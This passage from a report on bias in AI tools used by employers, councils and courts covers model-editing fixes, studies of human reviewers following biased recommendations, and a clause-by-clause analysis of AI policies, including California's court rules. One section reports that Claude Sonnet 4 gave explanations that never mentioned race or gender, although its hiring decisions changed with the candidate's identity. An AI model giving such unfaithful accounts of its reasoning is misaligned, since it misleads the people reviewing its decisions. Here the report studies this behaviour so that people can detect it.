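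They found the directions using fictional scenarios and tested them on real résumés to see whether the edit would work on unfamiliar material. The table shows average gaps across the four anti-bias instructions, with Meta's details in the prompt. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black candidates or women. The last column shows the largest race or gender gap, in either direction, that remained under any one instruction.

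| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after | Largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +0.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | −0.6 | +6.8 | +2.4 | 4.1 |

Unlike the instructions alone, the edit removed most of the large gaps. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but these figures are averages, in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Even with the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the third instruction. The edit also worked on the college clues, although it overshot slightly. Gemma-3 12B went from favouring the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points to favouring the other two by 2.1.

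The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 54% to 67%. The researchers attribute such changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but the rate rose for both Black and White candidates under every instruction, so the edit also made this model more lenient. An employer would have to recheck that the model was choosing suitable people.

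Other studies have found limits to editing a model's internals. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested several edits meant to switch the gender represented inside an older model, Llama-2-7B. After one simple edit, a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender 94% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. An edit can therefore change a model's behaviour without deleting the information. Free text is also harder to correct than a yes-or-no answer. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a small model with a different kind of internal edit was supposed to counter the claim "Boys are careless". It replied that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility", which repeats the insult without singling out boys.

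The main obstacle is access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose weights are public. A council that buys a note-taking tool would have to ask the vendor or developer to edit the model. The experiment also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so an institution worried about age or disability bias would need to find and test new directions.

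### Having a person review the output

Human review would solve the problem if reviewers noticed biased recommendations and overruled them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether they do. The 528 participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 usable screening rounds for 16 jobs. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Of the five candidates, two were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and one was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which participants were not paying attention.

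Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real models had ranked résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. Because participants chose three people, their choices had to favour one side. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
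|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched moderate bias in the AI recommendations almost exactly and followed severe bias about 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Hiring experience made no clear difference, though most participants had little of it. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test appeared to increase their selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

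The European Commission experiment suggests that discriminatory AI advice can influence professionals too, although they may be more resistant. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed it as readily as others followed a version without those traits. Neither group followed the AI closely, but the advice still changed the outcome. Staff working alone favoured women, while those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

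In a more hopeful result, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (2021) found that 1,345 civil servants did not selectively follow advice that matched a stereotype, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The civil servants were tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

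Human review also appears to have helped at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between 2023 and 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) Software recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could examine the list or ignore it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

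If Jobindex had contacted only the software's top choices, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list achieved 0.81, and those who examined it before doing their own search achieved 0.85. For this second group, the ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards.

The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole CV database, not among people qualified for each job, so a figure below 1 does not prove discrimination. Still, the recruiters' selections were clearly more balanced than the software's. The recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, which gave them more to compare than Wilson's participants had. Deliberate balancing probably does not fully explain the difference, because Jobindex hid names,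 photos and gender from the recruiters.

### Gaps that no single output reveals

Most reviewers see one output at a time, and a biased output may look reasonable on its own. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 considered the same résumé from a military IT specialist under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams because her skills were "transferable", but rejected Todd Baker partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. A manager who read only one of these explanations would probably find it sensible. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

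Models differ in how often their reasoning mentions traits such as race. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its reasoning, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A reviewer cannot assume that a trait had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

More careful reading would not solve the problem, because even a reviewer who notices every omission may see too few summaries to suspect a pattern. Suppose a council's note-taking tool omits a care need from 12% of women's summaries and 8% of men's. Twenty social workers each review 50 summaries, half about women and half about men. On average, each worker will see three omissions for women and two for men. Chance variation is larger than that difference, so about two in five workers will see at least as many omissions for men as for women.

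The expected totals across all 1,000 summaries are 60 omissions for women and 40 for men. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. Only someone who combines the 20 workers' results can see this evidence.

Human reviewers can correct errors that are visible in a single case. A social worker who compares a summary with the transcript can restore a missing diagnosis without knowing whether omissions are more common for women. If social workers corrected every omission, the gap between women and men would disappear from the final records. A nurse can also reject an overt stereotype, such as a claim that Black patients feel less pain.

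Human reviewers do not catch all of an AI system's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking court cases for facts such as a debtor's address and the date of the last payment. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people using it tended to do slightly worse than people who checked the same point without AI.

Someone also needs to monitor the results across all cases. Each social worker could record the omissions they correct, and a manager could compare the monthly totals for women and men. If the totals differ, a paired-profile audit could show whether the tool is the cause.

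Setting a limit on disparities in advance matters here too, because people can explain them away. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), people who saw differences in AI decisions often treated them as traits of the groups and judged whether those traits seemed plausible.

Monitoring also requires information that an institution may have removed to prevent bias. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names on many CVs. First names would be little help in monitoring disability. An institution can avoid this problem by storing protected characteristics separately, where monitoring staff can use them but the model and reviewers cannot.

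## What do organisations' AI policies say about bias?

Many published policies on generative AI warn staff about bias but don't assign work to anyone in particular. Pooling 20 social workers' corrections each month, for example, is not difficult, but it will happen only if it is somebody's job, and organisations usually assign such jobs in a policy.

### Counts from newsrooms and universities

Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, compared the public AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten European universities. They built a list of topics as they read, keeping those that at least two organisations in the same sector raised. They then marked whether each policy treated a topic as a warning or as a rule. These are their results for bias and privacy:

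| Sample | Topic | Rule | Warning only | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 newsrooms | Bias | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 newsrooms | Privacy | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 universities | Bias | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 universities | Privacy | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The two newsroom rules on bias come from the Guardian and from Mediahuis, a publisher in Belgium and the Netherlands. The Guardian discusses the need to "guard against the danger of bias" in models and their training data. Mediahuis says it will "watch out for biases in AI systems and work to address them". Neither specifies who must act, what they must do or by when, so both are closer to general commitments than to rules of behaviour. By contrast, the Swiss publisher Ringier bans staff from entering sensitive data about sources, employees or customers. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which kinds of bias the policies refer to, or what anyone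 should do about them.

The sample probably makes universities as a whole look better than they are, because it includes only those with public guidelines, and finding ten meant checking 27. On the other hand, all ten newsrooms require human oversight of AI output, so an editor may catch some biased copy even where the policy doesn't mention bias.

Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, also checked whether policies that raise an issue give guidance on acting on it. They gathered 21 university policies, ten of them from the United States and Canada, mainly through their own institutions and contacts. For each of 11 issues, including privacy and plagiarism, they scored how fully each policy discussed the issue and how far it offered actions to address it.

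Fourteen of the policies discussed biased outputs, but at least five of those proposed no actions. Only eight discussed discrimination against particular social groups. Thirteen discussed privacy, and at most two of those proposed no actions.

Mak and colleagues found that the policies with the most emphasis on compliance focused on academic integrity, plagiarism and intellectual property. They suggest this is because these topics are easy to connect to existing laws and university rules. This cannot fully explain the focus, because discrimination law also applies to universities, and many have had equality policies for years.

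There is less evidence from other sectors. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* cites an audit of American medical schools which found that many AI documents emphasised plagiarism and fewer covered ways of auditing AI use. *Mapping AI regulation in health care* analysed 240 policies from governments, regulators and standards bodies, up to January 2026. Most were advisory, and the policies often dealt with equity through broader requirements.

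Many employers have no AI policy. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed people who use ChatGPT at work: 121 participants worked for organisations without a policy on its use, and 103 for organisations with one. The survey was about privacy, so participants were not asked whether the policies covered bias.

### Four policies, clause by clause

Counts like these depend on what a researcher accepts as a rule or an action, so it helps to read some of the clauses. The table below classifies provisions from four documents. Georgetown University's *Fairness* is one of a set of short AI guidelines for staff and students at the American university. Socitm, a British association for public-service technology managers, publishes a template, now in its second version, that councils can adapt. The New Zealand Government's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025) advises government agencies.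 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns against irresponsible uses of technology, has published a summary of the principles its staff follow.

| Provision | Type | Who must act, and when | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University: be mindful of bias and take "appropriate steps" | General commitment | Every user, at no set time | Nothing definite |
| Socitm: do not generate discriminatory content | Behavioural rule, but only for overt cases | Every user, at all times | A text that is discriminatory on its face |
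| Socitm: complete an equality impact assessment | Procedural duty | Project lead, before deployment | No assessment on file |
| Socitm: review every output for bias | Procedural duty | Every user, before using or sharing it | An unreviewed output, if anyone keeps a log |
| New Zealand Government: check all results and keep reviewing | Procedural duty, worded as advice | Agency staff, continually | Hard to show without a record of the checks |
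| AlgorithmWatch: look for perspectives that are missing or underweighted | Procedural duty, left largely to judgement | The author, before using the output | An output used without critical review |

Georgetown's guideline lists concrete steps, such as reviewing outputs for signs of bias and using AI for high-risk functions only with the institution's authorisation. But it introduces them with "may include", so a user can skip all of them and still comply. Georgetown University in Qatar's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary for the university's Doha campus, reduces the guideline to one instruction, to be aware that outputs can contain bias.

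The New Zealand guidance recommends diverse teams, carefully written prompts and the involvement of Māori and other communities. It also says agencies need processes to ensure unbiased outputs, but its section on bias does not set one out. In the worked example about deciding whom to prioritise for support, all the checks concern the information that goes into the decision, and nobody compares which groups end up receiving support. A ranking based on accurate sources could still put disabled applicants last.

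AlgorithmWatch's AI policy has no principle specifically about discrimination. The closest provision, in the section on quality, is that staff should consider whether an output gives certain perspectives too much or too little weight. That suits an organisation that mostly publishes research and commentary, but it would be much less useful to a hospital or a recruiter, whose outputs affect the care or jobs people get.

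### A council template with named steps

Of the four, only Socitm's template turns the aim of fairness into a sequence of jobs for particular people:

1. Before deployment, the project lead completes an equality impact assessment, which identifies groups that the tool might disadvantage. The council's equality officer reviews and approves it where required.
2. The council's AI governance body defines the success criteria and the conditions for approval.
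3. The project lead runs a pilot and, for higher-risk uses, keeps the test scenarios, results and decisions.
4. If the pilot does not show a benefit for the intended use, the council must halt deployment.
5. After launch, staff review outputs for accuracy, fairness and bias before using them. The project lead considers a new assessment whenever the model, data or settings change, and the council reviews all assessments at least once a year.

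An auditor could ask a named person for a specific document at several of these points. Staff who break the policy may face disciplinary action.

The sequence still has gaps. The pilot must test "accuracy, reliability, resilience and fitness for purpose", but that list does not include fairness. A note-taking tool could pass with high average accuracy while omitting more of women's care needs than men's. The equality assessment must consider discriminatory consequences, but the template does not specify how to measure them or how large a difference the council will accept. A project lead could complete the form by writing that staff will check every summary. As the earlier example of 20 social workers showed, such checks can miss a difference that appears only in the combined results.

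The template is also inconsistent about products that a council buys. One clause requires an equality assessment whether the council builds or buys a tool. Another, on the duties of procurement staff, calls for a data protection assessment before implementation, which it notes is required by law, but for an equality assessment only "where possible". The template's example of a bought tool is Magic Notes, a note-taking product that Newcastle and Camden have used. A council in a hurry could therefore follow the weaker clause when buying this kind of product, whose summaries inform care.

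The exemptions cause a further problem. A project needs no equality assessment if it involves no personal or sensitive data, generates only non-personal content, or uses fully anonymised data. The same three exemptions apply to the data protection assessment, where they make sense because a project with no personal data poses little risk to privacy. They don't suit an equality assessment, because a project can produce biased output without using personal data. For example, a tool that illustrates council leaflets could draw every carer as a woman and every manager as a man. Anonymised records can also contain clues to ethnicity or sex, as the nameless Singaporean résumés did.

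Even so, the second version is a large improvement on the first, from 2023. Socitm's *Sample corporate policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence* reproduces that earlier text alongside a list of changes. Version one required staff to use AI in a way that "promotes fairness and avoids bias", and recommended a risk assessment that considered discrimination. It had no equality impact assessment, named roles or pilots. However, it did require councils that connected a model to their other software to test how it handled hateful or discriminatory inputs, and version two dropped that section.

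The older wording is still in use. Socitm's *Policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence*, the page that introduces the template, tells councils they may keep using version one. Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025) opens with nearly the same statement of purpose as version one. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) closely follows version one's paragraph on risk and lists bias among the impacts to consider. Many councils now need a policy, since 95% of English councils were using or trying out generative AI in 2025, according to Socitm's *GenAI template background updates and future considerations*.

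### The same documents on confidential data

Most of these documents are much clearer about what staff may type into an AI tool than about what to do with a biased answer. The next table adds two organisations. Georgia Tech's *Important Guidance Regarding DeepSeek AI* includes dos and don'ts for the American university's staff and students. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* reports on rules for New Zealand's public health service.

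| Organisation | Bias | Confidential or personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | Be mindful; take appropriate steps | Use personal data only in approved systems or with consent |
| Georgia Tech | Review content and remedy bias "as necessary" | Never enter sensitive data, even into an approved tool |
| Socitm, version one | Use AI in a way that avoids bias | Never enter confidential or personal data |
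| Socitm, version two | Assess, review, and do not generate discriminatory content | Do not enter without authorisation and a data protection assessment |
| New Zealand Government | Check all results | Keep sensitive or classified data out of public tools |
| AlgorithmWatch | Consider missing perspectives | Do not enter personally identifiable information |
| Digital Watch on Health New Zealand | Listed as a risk | Do not enter patient data into unapproved tools |

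Even AlgorithmWatch, which deliberately avoids what it calls "hard rules", sorts information into three tiers and says the top tier should stay out of generative AI tools whatever safeguards the vendor promises. If staff are unsure which tier applies, a team leader decides and records the decision for future cases.

Policies are not always firmer and more specific about privacy than about bias. In Kaffee and colleagues' sample, seven of the nine universities that raised privacy only warned about it. Georgetown University's *Intellectual Property & Confidentiality* uses "should" rather than "must", and the Qatar campus's line on privacy is about as vague as its line on bias. The New Zealand guidance is inconsistent: it recommends a risk assessment before staff put personal information into a public tool, but its worked example forbids doing so. Version two of the Socitm template is fairly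 specific about both privacy and bias.

Where the contrast does hold, it is partly because a data rule is easier to write and enforce than a fairness rule. Suppose a manager at Georgetown uses a public chatbot to draft 30 references and pastes in each person's staff file. The references call the women "warm" and the men "decisive". Georgetown University's *Privacy* limits personal data to approved systems unless the person consents or another approved exception applies, so pasting in even one file is probably a breach, and the chat history is proof of it. The manager may not have broken the fairness guideline. She can truthfully say that she kept bias in mind, and no single reference looks wrong.

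Organisations also had much of what they needed for data rules before generative AI arrived. Georgetown already classified its data by risk. New Zealand's government already had security labels, so its *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023) could advise against using generative AI for datasets classified as "SENSITIVE or above". Software can enforce such rules by blocking a website or stopping a labelled file from leaving the network, but there is no comparable label for biased text.

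For these reasons, bias rules need a different form, but they are still needed. A policy can forbid a use of AI as easily as it can forbid an input. For example, Health New Zealand's guidance bars staff from using unapproved tools for clinical decisions or personalised patient advice. The ban is mainly about safety, but it also prevents any biased recommendations those tools might have made, and a manager can check whether staff obey it.

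Data rules can also hinder bias testing. Version two of the Socitm template bars staff from entering information about health or ethnicity without authorisation. A council would need that authorisation to run a paired-profile audit on real care records, so it should plan for the audit in its data protection assessment or use invented records.

### Reasons to keep the wording general

AlgorithmWatch gives the clearest defence of general wording. Its staff use AI for many purposes, the tools change quickly, and a strict rule written for one case may be wrong for the next. Its staff survey in May 2025 also found that a use which is convenient for one person can help another overcome a serious barrier. A flat ban on AI drafting, for example, might disadvantage dyslexic employees most, even if the policy was meant to prevent discrimination.

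Staff at the organisation record difficult cases and decisions in a shared document, which team leaders discuss about once a month. Over time, these decisions should clarify the organisation's general principles, much as court rulings clarify a broadly worded law. This is a sensible way for a small organisation to learn which rules it needs, but it depends on staff recognising difficult cases, and few people would report a summary that looks normal.

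Rapid change in AI makes policies difficult to draft. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (Brown, 2026), written for Edinburgh's council, was first drafted in September 2024, and a committee approved it in March 2026. A rule about a particular model could have been obsolete before it took effect. The council plans to review the policy every quarter for the first year.

But a policy that may change can still be specific. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examined 55 policy documents on generative AI from universities, publishers and sector bodies, nearly half of them British. Of these, 32 include a note that they may change and 31 define categories of permitted use, so at least eight do both. Ansari was the only human coder and had help from a language model, so the counts may be slightly off. Rules on confidential data are specific despite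 the same pace of change, largely because they name types of information rather than products. A bias rule could likewise name types of decision.

A better argument for general wording is that there is no agreed way to measure bias. The examples of BMI advice and care records showed that identical outputs are not always fair, and neither is equally positive wording. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, notes a similar problem with harmful content, where consistent moderation policies are very hard to write because people disagree about what counts as harm. The lack of an agreed measure is a good reason not to put one measure in a policy for a whole organisation, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the rules for a single tool with a known purpose, where someone can decide what a fair output would look like.

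Managers may also worry that detailed rules will stop staff from thinking, but some rules protect staff's judgement. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that human judgement must remain the final authority in city government. It also calls for clearly defined limits on the role of AI and clear channels through which officials can question or override an output without penalty. With such channels, an official who doubts a recommendation knows whom to tell and that it is safe to do so.

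### What general wording leaves undone

The main weakness of a general commitment is that it assigns the work to everyone. Georgetown University's *Accountability* makes members of the university answerable for the results of their own AI use and for holding one another to account. No individual user can see whether the university's AI tools treat groups differently, and the fairness guideline does not assign any office to find out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024), a guide for companies writing their own policies, has a similar gap. It recommends systems to verify outputs for problems including bias but does not specify who is responsible for them, and it leaves continuous monitoring and testing outside its scope.

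Vague duties also get less attention than precise ones. Fairness often conflicts with profitability and efficiency, according to *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*. An employee who has a target of 40 case summaries a day and an instruction to be mindful of bias can expect the manager to check the number of summaries.

A general commitment gives the organisation little to enforce when something goes wrong. Breaches can lead to disciplinary action under both version one of the Socitm template and Carmarthenshire's policy. An employer can fairly discipline someone for entering a client's file into a banned tool, because the employee knew what the rule prohibited. Disciplining someone for failing to "avoid bias" is much harder to justify when the policy never explained how to avoid it. Some managers will therefore ignore the clause, and others may apply it only to people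 they already want to punish.

A more specific policy does not guarantee better conduct. Ansari points out that such documents record what an institution has declared, not what its staff do, and neither of the studies that counted bias provisions measured whether those provisions reduced discrimination. But a specific policy gives auditors a way to check conduct. For example, an auditor visiting a council that uses the second Socitm template can ask for the equality assessment, see who approved it, and check whether anyone reviewed it when the model changed.

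AlgorithmWatch recommends clearer and stricter rules for organisations that cannot be confident their staff care about the risks. A council with thousands of employees cannot be confident of that, but it does not need detailed rules for every email. The Socitm template offers a way to decide which uses need them, since it requires councils to identify "sensitive" and "restricted" uses, with health care, social care, benefits and housing as examples. Each council sets its own definitions, so one that defines these uses narrowly could exclude a note-taking tool on the grounds that it only writes summaries.

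## How can a ban on discrimination become a rule that staff can follow?

Most organisations publish only the final text of an AI policy. California's courts also published their drafts, the comments they received and their replies, so outsiders can see why the courts rejected more specific rules on bias.

California's Chief Justice created an AI task force in May 2024. By February 2025, 38 of the state's courts were using generative AI or planning to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). That month the task force issued a model policy for courts to copy or adapt. It then drafted a rule and a standard, received 19 public comments and revised both. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted them in July 2025.

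### A rule for staff and a standard for judges

Rule 10.430 required every California court to either prohibit generative AI or adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) lists what each policy must contain. The policy must cover staff in all their work, and judges in tasks outside their "adjudicative role", such as administration.

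Standard 10.80 applies to judges when they decide cases. Its terms are similar to those of the binding rule, but they set out what judges "should" do rather than what they must do. The task force declined to define "adjudicative role", so judges decide for themselves which of their tasks fall under the binding rule.

Both texts contain the same two provisions on bias. One forbids using generative AI "to unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact individuals or communities" on any of 19 listed grounds, or any other ground the law protects. The list includes socioeconomic status, which Britain's Equality Act leaves out. The other provision tells users to "take reasonable steps to remove any biased, offensive, or harmful content" from AI material they use.

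The ban forbids an act, as a behavioural rule does, but it gives staff little idea of what to do differently. Suppose a research attorney, a court lawyer who prepares cases for a judge, asks a model to summarise a file. The summary plays down a disabled claimant's evidence, and the attorney passes it on without noticing. It is unclear whether the ban covers this, since the attorney did not use AI "to" discriminate. A disparate impact would be even harder to notice from one attorney's cases. The same rule is far more concrete about confidentiality, naming driver's licence numbers, dates of birth and medical information among the things that staff must not enter into a public AI system.

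### What changed between the draft and the final rule

The task force published its draft rule in the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025). These are the main differences from the version that the council adopted:

| Subject | Draft, March 2025 | Final rule, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that need a policy | Those that permit generative AI | Those that do not prohibit it |
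| Discrimination | Ban on unlawful discrimination and disparate impact | Unchanged |
| Accuracy | Review material for accuracy and completeness | Take reasonable steps to verify accuracy and correct errors |
| Biased content | Review material for it | Take reasonable steps to remove it |
| Disclosure to the public | When AI produced a "substantial portion" of a work | When AI produced all of it |

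A San Francisco judge prompted the change to the first row by pointing out that a court could avoid the draft rule if it neither permitted nor prohibited AI. Changing a few words fixed this, but the provisions on bias were harder to improve.

The task force gave its reasons in a June 2025 report, published with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). A committee of court leaders had asked it to delete "unlawfully" from the ban as redundant. The task force kept the word but acknowledged that the ban itself was not strictly necessary, because such discrimination was already illegal. It had included the ban mainly to make courts aware that AI can produce discriminatory outputs.

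The word "unlawfully" does have a purpose, because courts may lawfully treat people differently on some of the listed grounds, for example by waiving fees for people on low incomes. Without it, the ban might stop a clerk from using AI to sort applications for fee waivers. But the word also means that staff need to know discrimination law to know what the ban forbids. Even the task force's chair simplified the provision for the council. Hill's slides, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025), describe it as a ban on unlawful discrimination and leave out disparate impact.

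#### Checking prompts

Mark Griffin of the California Lawyers Association suggested that staff also review their prompts for bias. The task force replied that requiring unbiased prompts could obstruct legal research, since an attorney working on a discrimination case may have to describe biased language. It preferred to address prompts through education and guidance.

That is a good objection to banning biased language from prompts, but Griffin asked only for a review. An attorney could review a prompt, see that an offensive phrase comes from the evidence, and leave it in. A court could also limit the duty to standing prompts, which staff reuse from case to case. These prompts rarely need to quote anyone, and a badly worded one can affect hundreds of people.

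#### Removing biased content

Two commenters noticed that staff could comply with the draft model policy by reviewing biased output and then using it anyway. The Judicial Council of California's one-page summary, *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), had already described the policy as requiring users to correct such output, but the draft required them only to review it. The task force agreed to change the wording.

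The rule requires "reasonable steps" so that compliance can be determined. Nobody can prove that a document contains no bias, so nobody could verify that a duty to remove all of it had been met. A duty to take steps at least concerns what a person did. But the rule names no steps and requires no record of them. If an attorney skims a summary for two minutes and sees nothing offensive, neither the attorney nor an auditor can tell from the rule whether that was enough.

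The revision also dropped a requirement, in the draft's accuracy clause, that staff check that material was complete. That requirement would have covered omissions, such as the women's diagnoses that Gemma's summaries left out. The final rule requires staff only to remove bias, and an omission leaves nothing in the text to delete. Staff also have to infer that they must look for bias, because the duties to verify and correct apply only to accuracy. The task force dropped "complete" for the same reason that it added "reasonable steps". It is hard to prove that any summary is complete, but an attorney can check one against a short list of things it must contain.

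#### Refusing to list tools and uses

Six commenters wanted to keep AI out of judges' decisions. Lamar Baker, an appeals court judge, warned that the standard would let a judge file an opinion written by a model after merely reading it. The task force answered that the state's code of judicial ethics probably forbids this already, and left the question to the ethics committees.

The task force also argued that specific bans are harder to write than they look. One commenter proposed forbidding AI for "any task that may affect the substance of an adjudicative decision". That would rule out established legal research tools, and even a grammar checker that runs on a generative model. Whether a use is acceptable depends on both the tool and the task, since correcting the grammar of one paragraph is very different from writing most of a document. The task force concluded that any list would cover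 both too much and too little, and that a rule of court would lag behind the technology.

These objections are strong against a single list for the whole state but much weaker against a list in one court's policy, because that court knows which tools it has bought and can amend its policy when those tools change. The task force accepted this, and the rule expressly allows courts to restrict particular tools or tasks, or to require approval for them.

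Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School, proposed several duties that would have made compliance with the rule easier to check. Each court would have to name a responsible officer, evaluate tools before buying them, review its policy every year and set up a way to report misuse. For the model policy, she suggested records of medium- and high-risk uses, showing the tool, its purpose and who reviewed the output. The task force replied that the additions to the rule went beyond what it had consulted on, and that it would consider the rest as time and resources allowed.

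### What individual courts adopted

The task force expected local policies to supply the detail, but the rule lets courts comply by copying the model policy word for word. The Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) adopted its policy on 15 December, the deadline. Its ban on discrimination is identical to the model's. Its clause on biased content keeps the model's warning that AI systems may learn from biased material, but replaces the duty to review with the rule's "reasonable steps". The policy does not assign anyone to test for bias, require a record or set a consequence for a breach.

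The February model policy offered courts optional clauses on confidentiality, approval of tools, copyright and security, but none on bias, so a court that wanted to do more about bias had to write its own clause. Santa Barbara went further on other subjects by adopting two of the optional clauses, which require users to opt out of data collection where possible and choose strong passwords.

Some courts added training. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that courts in Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties made it mandatory, and that Los Angeles trains people, although its policy does not require it. Training could help staff recognise a stereotype, but not a pattern that shows only when cases are compared. The Judicial Council itself offers no AI training, according to the same article. This weakens the task force's answer on prompts,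 which relied on education to cover what the rule did not.

### Use and enforcement in 2026

Sawicki (2026), in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, found that most of California's 58 superior courts, which hold the state's trials, had chosen to allow generative AI. Actual use seems to be less common. Of the 51 courts that replied to questions from the news organisation CalMatters, about a dozen said they used AI tools, according to *California Judges Test AI Court Assistant Without Telling Litigants*, HSJ Chronicle's edited version of the CalMatters investigation.

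The most ambitious project is in Los Angeles, where the court began testing software from a company called Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft rulings. A spokesperson said the tests involve motions that judges have already decided, though the contract also allows use in live cases. Riverside's court is running a smaller test with seven attorneys.

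CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* reports that Learned Hand tests its product for bias but has not published the results. The Los Angeles court reviews the tool every quarter and says it applies the same standards it would apply to a law clerk, including accurate research and neutral writing. Text written in a neutral tone could still omit information, as the care summaries did.

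Some judges worry about where the court might use the tool next. The contract would allow the court to use it to assess petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground that racial bias affected it. The court and the company both deny planning to do so. One judge told CalMatters that colleagues might cling to the software's first analysis. Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which people mostly followed biased recommendations, suggests this fear is realistic.

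The people in those cases may never learn that a court used AI. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI produced an entire document, so a ruling that AI drafted and a judge edited needs no label. A litigant who suspects that a summary was unfair would not know to ask how the court produced it.

None of these reports describes a court disciplining anyone for biased AI output. Courts have been more willing to act on inaccuracy. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* describes *Campos v. Munoz*, in which a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking its citations. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but to show that a summary was biased, a litigant would need other summaries to compare it with, and the rule does not require courts to keep any.

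### A redraft for one task

A court could keep the general ban and add a specific clause for each sensitive task. The clause below, for summaries of case files, is an invented example.

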